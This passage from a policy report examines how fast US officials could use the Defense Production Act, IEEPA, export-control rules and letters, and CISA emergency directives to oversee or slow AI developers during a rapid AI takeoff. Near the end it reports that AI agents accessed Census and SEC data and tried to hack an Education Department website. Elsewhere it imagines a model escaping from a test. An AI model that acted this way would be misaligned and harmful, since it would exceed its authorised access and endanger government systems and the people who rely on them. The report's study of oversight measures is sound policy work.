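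Section 705, which Biden used, is the power with the firmest legal basis. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. In November 2026, the department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for the military, according to Newsroom America.

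Some Republicans and industry groups objected to Biden's use of section 705. They argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found these arguments weak but conceded that the request was unusual, since past surveys had collected information about an industry at a single point in time, while Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely. No company sued, so no court settled the question.

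Early in a takeoff, officials could use section 705 to ask every leading developer each week for figures like those METR gathered at Anthropic, which might shorten the recognition lag by months. The statute doesn't require officials to give companies a minimum time to answer. A regulation under the Act normally needs 30 days of public comment, but the department can postpone the comment period if circumstances are urgent. It can also send a subpoena, which needs no comment period because it is not a regulation. The maximum penalty for refusing is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but executives would probably take the prison term seriously, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

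The Act also lets the government put its own contracts first. A company that receives a *priority-rated* order generally has to accept it and fill it before its other work. On March 27, 2020, Trump told the health department to use this power to get ventilators from General Motors. Twelve days later, the department announced a contract for 30,000 of them. In a takeoff, officials could use the same power to get computing time from cloud companies or advanced chips from chipmakers.

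The priorities power might also make AI more dangerous. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on military use. He labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court considered whether the Act allowed what he had threatened. But the threat shows that officials may see the Act as a way to get more from an AI developer when others want to slow the developer down.

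Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can normally face an antitrust suit. Section 708, a less familiar part of the Act, gives them a defence if the president approves their voluntary agreement. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause or pace the growth of their training runs.

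Such agreements can take months. Trump delegated this power for the Covid-19 response on March 27, 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect 143 days later, on August 17. Officials had to hold a public meeting, write the terms and consult the antitrust authorities. They could shorten this considerably by preparing a text beforehand, but a government that starts from nothing is unlikely to finish within three months.

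### Whether the Act could halt a training run

Nobody has used the Defense Production Act to stop a company from developing a technology. The best textual argument for doing so rests on the allocations power, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government could use this power to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its safety conditions, or to order companies that don't meet them to work on something other than dangerous models.

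The institute calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely. No administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, and its limits are uncertain. Even during the pandemic, officials used only the priorities power, and only to increase supply. The Act also does not allow these powers to be used to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence. Advanced chips might well meet that test, but a company would have plenty of grounds for a court challenge.

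A government in a hurry might do better to buy the computing time. It could place a priority-rated order with the cloud company whose data centre hosts the training run and use the machines for defence work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, which would slow or stop the run. This is much closer to how officials have used the Act before, but the government would need a genuine use for a huge amount of computing, and money to pay for it. A judge who decided that the work was a pretext could suspend the order. The order would also be harder to justify against a developer that owns its data centres and doesn't rent them out.

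Either way, the legal risk is greatest for a halt, which is the measure a takeoff might call for. Officials who expect to need one should therefore want a statute that clearly authorises it, and should treat the Defense Production Act as a stopgap that might last until a court rules on it.

### Why the Act might not be available

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress last passed a multiyear renewal in 2019, and the temporary powers lapsed when it expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since revived them through short extensions. Section 708 has no expiry date, so during a lapse the president could still approve voluntary agreements, but could not place new priority-rated orders or use section 705 to demand new reports.

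The administration used the Act at least twice in 2026. On June 11, Trump found that conditions might pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported. That wording comes from section 708, which never lapsed, so the finding doesn't show that the temporary powers were in force. In October the administration said it would spend money under the Act to raise production of petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. That money comes from one of the temporary parts, so those parts were evidently back in force by then.

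As of December 2026, the temporary powers in the Defense Production Act still expire unless Congress renews them. Congress often puts such renewals into short-term funding bills. In September 2026, one of these bills extended a different law, on sharing information about cyber threats, from the end of that month only to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Before anyone drafts an AI order under the Defense Production Act, a lawyer should check the date in its latest extension. If the Act lapsed during a takeoff, Congress would have to pass a statute before the president could place a new priority-rated order.

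### What IEEPA could compel

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a permanent statute passed in 1977, is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions. The president first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

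An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) can take effect the moment the president signs it. The national emergency behind the order lasts a year, and the president can renew it. Several existing emergencies deal with technology, including one on foreign hacking that dates from 2015, so an official might not need a new declaration. People who deliberately break an IEEPA order face up to 20 years in prison, a far stronger deterrent than the penalties in the Defense Production Act.

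The president could do a lot against foreign actors under IEEPA within two weeks. An order could forbid American cloud companies to rent computing power to specified foreign customers, stop American investment in a foreign AI laboratory, or freeze that laboratory's assets in the United States. It could also block many sales of an American developer's technology to foreign companies.

The president can still lose this speed by choosing to write detailed rules, because a rule for a whole industry needs far more drafting than a sanction on a named company. In August 2023, Biden used IEEPA to order limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Treasury Department took comments and wrote definitions, and the limits took effect on January 2, 2025, 512 days after the order. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers also used IEEPA, and the Commerce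 Department still hasn't finished that rule.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) mostly doesn't cover an American company that trains a model in an American data centre. It requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad and property that involves a foreign interest. Government lawyers could point to the risk that a foreign state will steal the model, and to the foreign investors and customers that most large developers have. A court might accept that argument as grounds for restricting the foreigners' own transactions with the company. It is much less likely to accept that the president can shut down all of the company's computers because an investor from Abu Dhabi holds a minority stake.

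IEEPA also doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news, with people abroad. Judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. An AI company could argue that a model's weights or answers are informational materials too. Courts have also become less willing to read other parts of the statute broadly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs.

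The next table compares these powers with a voluntary request. The third column gives rough estimates of how soon a government that has already drafted the text could get a company to start complying.

| Route | What the government could get | Fastest plausible start | Main weakness in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Reports, testimony and inspections | Days | Cannot stop development by itself |
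| Defense Production Act: priorities | Computing time, chips or services ahead of other customers | About two weeks | The government needs a real use for them |
| Defense Production Act: allocations | Control over who gets scarce chips or computing | Weeks | Unused since the Cold War, so a lawsuit is likely |
| IEEPA | An end to specified dealings with foreigners | Same day | Weak against a domestic training run |
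| Voluntary request | Anything the company accepts | Same day | The company can refuse or change its mind |

The Institute for Law & AI also reviewed powers under other existing laws, including the Atomic Energy Act and a 1934 law that lets the president take over communications facilities in an emergency, but thought them less promising. It concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

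### Asking companies to agree

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry. At the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's private work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice.

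A task force can shorten the recognition lag if it brings the people who see the evidence together with those who can sign an order. But the president cannot give it any power over companies that its member agencies don't already have. An industry accord likewise has little legal force on its own. If a company breaks a public promise to its customers, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to sue it for deception. A lawsuit would take at least months, and a promise made privately to the White House would be harder to enforce this way.

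A request from the NSA has had more visible results. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the government. According to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency then asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had largely stopped in November. VandeHei confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

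The laboratories' public reply was more guarded. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop those models from helping with new attacks (Anthropic, 2026). They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such sensitive work.

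If Reuters's sources are right, three competing companies stopped a promising line of research without any statute, rule or public order. Outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies took to stop after their discoveries, because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret. But VandeHei dates the private conversations between the companies and the administration to the summer, which suggests that weeks or months passed before the first pause.

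The pause on cryptography research is only weak evidence that AI companies would also pause a takeoff. Research into breaking encryption earns an AI company little money, and publishing an attack would make it many enemies. Research into better AI is the core of its business, and a company that paused it would worry about losing its lead to any competitor that refused. The cryptography pause has already caused similar complaints. One of Reuters's sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models are by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research freely.

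The NSA may share some of these doubts about relying on goodwill. It has sent the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, what legal basis they would have or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department's export powers are one possible legal basis, because the department has traditionally controlled exports of American cryptography. It can change export rules without asking for comments first.

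## Interim final rules and export licensing letters

The Commerce Department can change export controls faster than most agencies can change their rules. Its latest chip rule took effect three days after the text became public, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending a letter. Agencies that regulate business inside the United States usually need *good cause* to skip public comment, and a court may decide that they didn't have it. The three days understate how long the government took to respond, because officials had known for years about the problem the chip rule addresses.

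### How an interim final rule works

An *interim final rule* is a binding rule that an agency publishes without proposing it first, and it usually takes effect at once. The agency takes comments afterwards and says it will consider them before issuing a permanent version. *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking* (Squillace 2024) points out that the APA never mentions this kind of rule. An agency with a valid reason to skip the proposal doesn't have to take comments at any stage, but asking for them makes a lawsuit less likely.

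Agencies often never issue the permanent version. GAO reviewed 116 major interim final rules and found that agencies had followed only 52 with a final rule. In a takeoff, the interim text would probably be the only one that mattered, so a badly chosen threshold could do harm before anyone outside the government had commented on it. But the agency could correct it quickly. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic loan scheme, published revisions to its first interim rule on June 16, 2020, and more revisions two days later.

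### What counts as good cause

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must state its reasons in the rule. Seidenfeld (2023), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, describes what each ground traditionally meant:

- **Impracticable:** the delay would stop the agency from dealing with an unforeseen emergency that threatens health, safety or national security.
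- **Unnecessary:** the rule is so trivial or uncontroversial that nobody would have much to say about it.
- **Contrary to the public interest:** advance notice would make the rule less effective.

The third ground suits a rule on AI development well, because developers could start their training runs early if an agency proposed a limit two months ahead. The second ground would not help, since AI companies would want to comment on the rule. The first ground is uncertain because the emergency is supposed to be unforeseen, and forecasters have been publishing dates for a takeoff since at least 2025. Judges have also often refused to accept urgency that an agency created by waiting. An agency would therefore do better to cite a specific recent event, such as a model escaping from a test, than a trend that was already widely known.

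In GAO's review, agencies claimed good cause for 82 interim final rules and usually gave more than one ground. They said taking comments first would be contrary to the public interest in 75 cases, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13.

Courts say they read the exception narrowly, but they disagree on how closely to check an agency's reasons. Seidenfeld cites one federal appeals court that largely defers to the agency, another that decides the question afresh and a third that declined to choose. An agency's lawyers therefore can't be sure how a judge would treat an emergency AI rule, and a court could strike the rule down if the agency loses.

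Scholars disagree about whether agencies should use the good cause exception more. Seidenfeld thinks ordinary rulemaking has become so slow that courts should tolerate more interim final rules, as long as objective evidence shows that the interim rule improves on the existing situation. Squillace thinks agencies should avoid claiming good cause for major rules, where public comment matters most. That is sensible advice for ordinary regulation. But a rule written during a takeoff, though probably major, would respond to something much closer to the kind of emergency the exception was meant for.

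A 2020 Supreme Court decision, *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, may have made it easier for agencies to issue interim final rules. The court suggested that such a rule satisfies the APA as long as the agency requests comments, even without good cause. Squillace considers this an apparent mistake, because it would let agencies put any rule into force before hearing from the public. An agency could cite the decision as a backup argument, but relying on it alone would be risky.

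### The military and foreign affairs exemption

An agency doesn't need an emergency if it can use the APA's exemption for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Agencies rarely use this exemption for major rules, and GAO found it in only 3 of the 116.

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to widen the Administrative Procedure Act's foreign affairs exemption with a notice that treats control of trade across the US border as a foreign affairs function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether it qualifies, and one imagined a judge asking why Rubio's opinion should matter.

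A rule on a domestic company's training run would have a much weaker claim to the exemption than a rule on foreign cloud customers, even if the armed forces were likely to use the model later.

### How often agencies skip the proposal

Federal agencies published 1,177 major rules between January 20, 2013, and January 20, 2025. GAO identified 128 that agencies had issued without a prior proposal, of which 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the interim final rules (71%).

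The 128 rules are about 11% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because GAO counted only rules that agencies labelled interim or direct final. In an earlier study, which Seidenfeld cites, GAO found that about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 had no prior proposal.

Of the rules in GAO's new review, agencies issued ten or fewer in each ordinary year, 45 in 2020, and 24 in 2021. Fifty-five of the rules responded to the pandemic, and agencies claimed good cause for 41 of those. But 30 of the 55 carried out the Paycheck Protection Program, and Congress had told the SBA to write those rules without the usual notice. For 14 of the 30, the SBA relied on that instruction alone. Congress could put a similar instruction in an AI statute so that the agency wouldn't have to argue for good cause during a crisis.

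Agencies also did less analysis when they were in a hurry. They described the economic effects of only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules, compared with 38 of the 41 interim rules they had issued before the pandemic.

GAO did not judge whether the claims of good cause were valid or measure how long agencies took to write the rules. Drafting time is what a planner would most want to know, because drafting takes up most of the time when an agency skips the proposed rule. The table gives rough estimates of it for four pandemic rules from GAO's list, counting from a public event that made a rule likely.

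| Interim final rule | Starting point | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Paycheck Protection Program rule | March 27, 2020: president signs the CARES Act | April 15, 2020 | 19 |
| Vaccination or testing at large employers | September 9, 2021: president announces the policy | November 5, 2021 | 57 |
| Changes to Medicare and Medicaid | January 31, 2020: health department declares an emergency | April 6, 2020 | 66 |
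| Protection from Covid-19 in health care workplaces | January 21, 2021: president asks OSHA to consider a rule | June 21, 2021 | 151 |

Four hand-picked rules can't give a reliable average, but none of these would have been published within two weeks. The SBA did put its text online after six days so that banks could start lending. Three of the four rules would have fitted into three months if officials had recognised the problem on the first day. An AI safety rule would be more like the two workplace rules, which put duties on employers, than the fastest rule, which gave money away.

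### Why export controls are different

GAO's list of 116 contains no export controls, although the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used interim final rules for its chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. Both appear in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau issued another interim final rule in December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. GAO used White House data to identify major rules, so presumably those data did not class the chip controls as major.

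The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't need good cause for these rules, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its work from the APA's requirements for a proposal, public comments and a delayed effective date. A rule can therefore address those requirements in one sentence, as the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) does. The act also exempts the bureau's work from the part of the APA under which companies normally sue agencies, so a company challenging an export control needs another legal route, such as a constitutional claim.

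The exemption makes practical sense because foreign buyers would stock up if they had two months' warning. But Congress hasn't extended it to every policy with the same aim. The Treasury Department's new rules on American investment in Chinese AI, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), are going through the ordinary process and are only a proposal, with comments due by December 7, 2026.

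The bureau sometimes gives companies time to prepare anyway. It made controls public on October 17, 2023, that took effect only on November 17, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Planners should therefore check the effective dates in each rule rather than assume that an interim final rule applies immediately.

The same freedom lets the bureau undo a control just as quickly. On September 30, 2025, it published an interim final rule that extended licence requirements to many companies owned by businesses on its restricted lists. It suspended the rule 41 days later, on November 10, during a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, without considering the comments it had received on the original rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy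 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also eased the policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls restricted the shipping of advanced chips to China, but they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was meant to close this gap. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.)

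| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | Bureau advises that export controls don't cover cloud computing |
| 2014 | Bureau repeats that advice |
| October 7, 2022 | Bureau restricts exports of advanced chips to China but leaves remote access open |
| October 2023 | Bureau asks the public how it should deal with cloud access |
| September 2024 | House passes a bill on remote access, which the Senate never takes up |
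| November 16, 2026 | Text of the new rule becomes public |
| November 19, 2026 | Rule takes effect |
| January 19, 2027 | Comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Existing data centres need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a history of the rule by the law firm Wiley, describes the advice of 2009 and 2014 and calls the rule "long-awaited". Remote access mattered little to AI policy in 2009 but a great deal from October 2022, when renting became an obvious way around the new limits. The rule took effect 1,504 days later. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed it but said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

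No procedure required most of that delay. The bureau could have issued an interim final rule any day after October 2022 if the administration had agreed on one and the bureau's lawyers had accepted that the statute covered remote access. The pressure to finally issue the rule also came partly from outside the bureau. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This suggests that a determined White House can get around a slow agency by having someone else write the rule.

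The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a leading AI laboratory. The bureau counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading the work across several sites.

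Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also mentions a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. The 90-day deadline may be tight, because under a 1995 executive order the government can take 90 days to decide a licence application. But that deadline would be far too long for a three-month takeoff. If the takeoff had begun on the day the text became public, the existing data centres could have kept serving their Chinese customers until day 93.

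The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This power is small, but it would be quicker to use in a crisis because officials wouldn't have to reopen the rest of the rule.

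### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule also formally rescinded the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which never had any practical effect. The Bureau had issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

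The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on January 13, 2025, without first being published as a proposal. But companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, and some security requirements for data centres were not due until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Chipmakers and several allied governments objected in the meantime. On May 13, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

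The rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, since some repeated older guidance. As late as June 2026, the bureau had to explain that companies still needed licences to send advanced chips to businesses headquartered in China, wherever those businesses operated, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026).

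The AI Diffusion Rule had legal force on the day the bureau released it, but companies had four months before they had to comply, and a new administration dropped the rule in that time. The rule therefore protected nobody, and its effective date is a misleading measure of its success. Some delay was hard to avoid because the rule covered the whole world. But the bureau might have saved part of it by making the control on model weights apply at once, since only a handful of companies had models powerful enough to be covered.

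The rescission removed the specific control on model weights. To stop a developer from moving its best model to a data centre abroad during a takeoff, officials would now have to write a new rule or rely on a more general power.

### Letters to named companies

The quickest way to impose an export control is to send a company a letter. Under the export regulations, the bureau can tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer because there is an unacceptable risk that the product will end up in a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme or an advanced Chinese supercomputer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. An official can also give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the notice, and deliberately ignoring it can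 lead to up to 20 years in prison.

Nvidia has received several of these notices:

- **August 2022.** On August 26, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, with immediate effect. Nvidia told investors five days later that about $400 million in quarterly sales to China was at risk. The bureau turned the restriction into a general rule on October 7, 42 days after the letter.
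- **October 2023.** The new chip controls were due to take effect on November 17. On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the limits on its most powerful chips applied immediately, which brought the date forward by 25 days for the company that mattered most.
- **April 2025.** On April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits, to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. In July the government changed course and said it would grant licences.

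The 2022 letter is the best precedent for controlling exports during a takeoff. Officials stopped the most important exports on the first day and spent the next six weeks writing a rule for everyone else. A letter needs much less drafting than a rule because it doesn't have to define a whole class of products or anticipate every kind of customer. It also avoids the advance warning that a proposed rule would give.

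Letters work best when there are few companies to write to, as with advanced chips and frontier AI. The bureau could write to every leading American developer in an afternoon and require a licence before they sent unreleased model weights to particular countries. It would have to connect the weights to one of the risks in the regulations, but a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably meet that test.

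A letter could also affect some work inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. A developer that received a broad letter might therefore have to cut off some of its foreign researchers from its newest model until they had licences. This could slow the company considerably, but it would be a clumsy way to make AI safer, because American staff could continue the training run and some of the people who lost access might be working on safety.

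Like other export controls, a letter can't simply halt a domestic training run. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a small but capable developer that officials forgot would have no duty to comply.

The bureau doesn't normally publish these letters. The public learned of the 2022 and 2025 letters because Nvidia, as a listed company, had to warn its investors. A private AI developer might not disclose a letter, and then other governments and outside researchers could not tell whether a safeguard was in place. Officials can also withdraw a letter easily and quietly. In May 2025 the bureau told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and it dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal.

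### China's draft controls

China can also impose export controls on the day it announces them. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. The change took effect immediately and gave Beijing a say over any sale.

China's approach to AI in October 2026 was more gradual. On October 16, the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology that is already public.

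Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The ministry therefore learns of planned exports straight away, while companies can still argue about which technologies should need a licence.

The American bureau did roughly the opposite in November 2026, when it brought its licence requirement into force and then asked for comments. That gives stronger protection from the start if the text is right. The Chinese approach is better suited to an uncertain early warning, because officials can collect information at once, before they have settled on the restrictions. An American agency could copy it by requiring reports immediately through an interim final rule while proposing the more controversial limits through the ordinary process. If the takeoff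 turned out to be real, the agency would already have the reports and better evidence of good cause for bringing the limits into force early.

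## Emergency directives to agencies and infrastructure operators

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order other civilian agencies to disconnect or repair a computer system within a day, but it has no such power over private companies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Department of Energy can give emergency orders to the companies that run pipelines and the electricity grid. None of these powers was designed to stop an AI developer's training run. In a takeoff, officials would mainly use them to protect the government and essential services from AI-driven hacking. Past cases suggest that systems are rarely safe within a day, even when an order sets a one-day deadline.

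### What CISA can order

Congress created the emergency directive in December 2015. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue one in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, flaw or incident that seriously endangers an agency's information security. A separate law delegates this power to CISA's director. A directive can require "any lawful action" in running a system that handles agency information, and it needs no public comment or waiting period.

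Reasonable suspicion is an unusually low standard, well below the one for Britain's emergency regulations. But CISA must state its reasons and how long the directive will last, choose the least intrusive means, and keep the directive in force for as short a time as it can.

CISA uses a *binding operational directive* for lasting problems, such as agencies being slow to update their software. Congress authorised these directives in 2014. The White House budget office sets the security policies that the directives carry out, and it can revise or repeal any directive that departs from them.

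Both kinds of directive bind only civilian agencies in the executive branch. They don't apply to national security systems, the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department's important systems. The NSA has had a similar power over national security systems since 2022, under a presidential memorandum.

CISA cannot fine an agency that disobeys a directive. The budget office can pressure the agency through its funding, but that takes far longer than a day. If a threat is imminent and the Secretary decides that a directive would not get a response in time, the statute lets CISA use its own intrusion-prevention tools on the agency's systems. The Secretary must make that decision personally and tell the agency first.

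### From disclosure to deadline

The table shows three emergency directives that CISA issued on the day the public learned of the problem. The last column gives the earliest known date of the attackers' activity.

| Product | Disclosure and directive | First deadlines | Attackers active since |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | December 13, 2020 | Report by noon on December 14 | 2019 |
| Cisco firewalls | September 25, 2025 | Send memory files by the end of September 26 | May 2025 or earlier |
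| Cisco SD-WAN | February 25, 2026 | List devices by the end of February 26 and patch them by 5 p.m. on February 27 | 2023 |

SolarWinds makes Orion, software for managing large computer networks. On December 13, 2020, the company disclosed that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into some versions of Orion (Gray, Bower and colleagues, 2020, *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Federal Agencies to Mitigate Compromise of SolarWinds*). That night, CISA (2020) issued its fifth emergency directive, which required agencies to immediately disconnect or switch off affected products and confirm by noon the next day that they had. The US government later identified the attackers as Russian intelligence.

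CISA could set such a short deadline because the order was crude. *ED 21-01* explained that disconnecting the software was the only known remedy and barred agencies from reinstalling Orion until they received further guidance. CISA issued that guidance on December 18 and replaced it on December 30 and again on January 6. The final reports were due on January 25, 43 days after the directive. The Commerce Department's 2022 letter to Nvidia similarly gave officials time to write a detailed rule.

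On September 25, CISA (2025) issued a directive on Cisco firewalls that gave agencies until the end of the next day to send in copies of their devices' memory, so that analysts could look for intruders. Agencies also had one day to apply the first patches. But Cisco had been investigating the attacks with several government agencies since May, so at least some officials had known about them for about four months.

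On February 25, 2026, Cisco disclosed several flaws in its SD-WAN products, which connect an organisation's offices over a wide area. Attackers had exploited one of the flaws since 2023, according to CERT-EU's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* (2026). CISA issued its emergency directive the same day, although its parent department had been without funding since February 14 and the staff were working without pay, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The same funding lapse delayed CISA's rule on cyber incident reporting, so emergency powers can keep working when ordinary rulemaking stops.

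This directive also reached some private companies indirectly, because they wanted to keep their government customers. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider on its list that evening. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave them the same deadline as the agencies, about 47 hours away. They had to patch only the parts of their business that FedRAMP had approved for government customers.

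CISA has set similar deadlines since. In May 2026, Cisco released a patch for another SD-WAN flaw on a Thursday, and agencies had until Sunday to apply it, The Record reported. On October 27, CISA gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

A deadline of one to three days would fit easily into a two-week takeoff. But in all three cases in the table, the attackers had been at work for months or years before CISA issued its directive. If officials took as long to recognise a takeoff, the two weeks could pass before they issued a directive.

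CISA could also use an emergency directive against an AI system on government networks. In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. If similar agents were a continuing threat, CISA could order civilian agencies to block them and to disconnect any of the developer's products that gave them access. The developer might lose some government revenue but could keep training its next model.

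The federal government has ordered agencies to remove one company's products before. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security used a binding operational directive to make agencies stop using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Agencies had 90 days before they had to start removing the software, so an emergency directive would be the better choice in a takeoff.

### The directive of June 2026

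On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing software flaws according to how dangerous they are. President Trump had signed the order on frontier AI eight days earlier, and CISA said the directive reflected that order's priorities. Agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw:

- **Exposure:** can people outside the agency reach the affected device over the internet?
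- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, the ones attackers are already using?
- **Automation:** could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- **Impact:** would the attacker gain total control of the device, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, including that it gives an attacker total control, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least dangerous flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that 1% of the flaws at one large agency needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for an upgrade.

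CISA gave two reasons related to AI. *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes and work out how to exploit it. In an accompanying blog post, two CISA officials added that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" at which researchers and adversaries discover new flaws. Agencies therefore have more flaws to patch and may have less time to patch each one, so CISA let them postpone the less urgent work.

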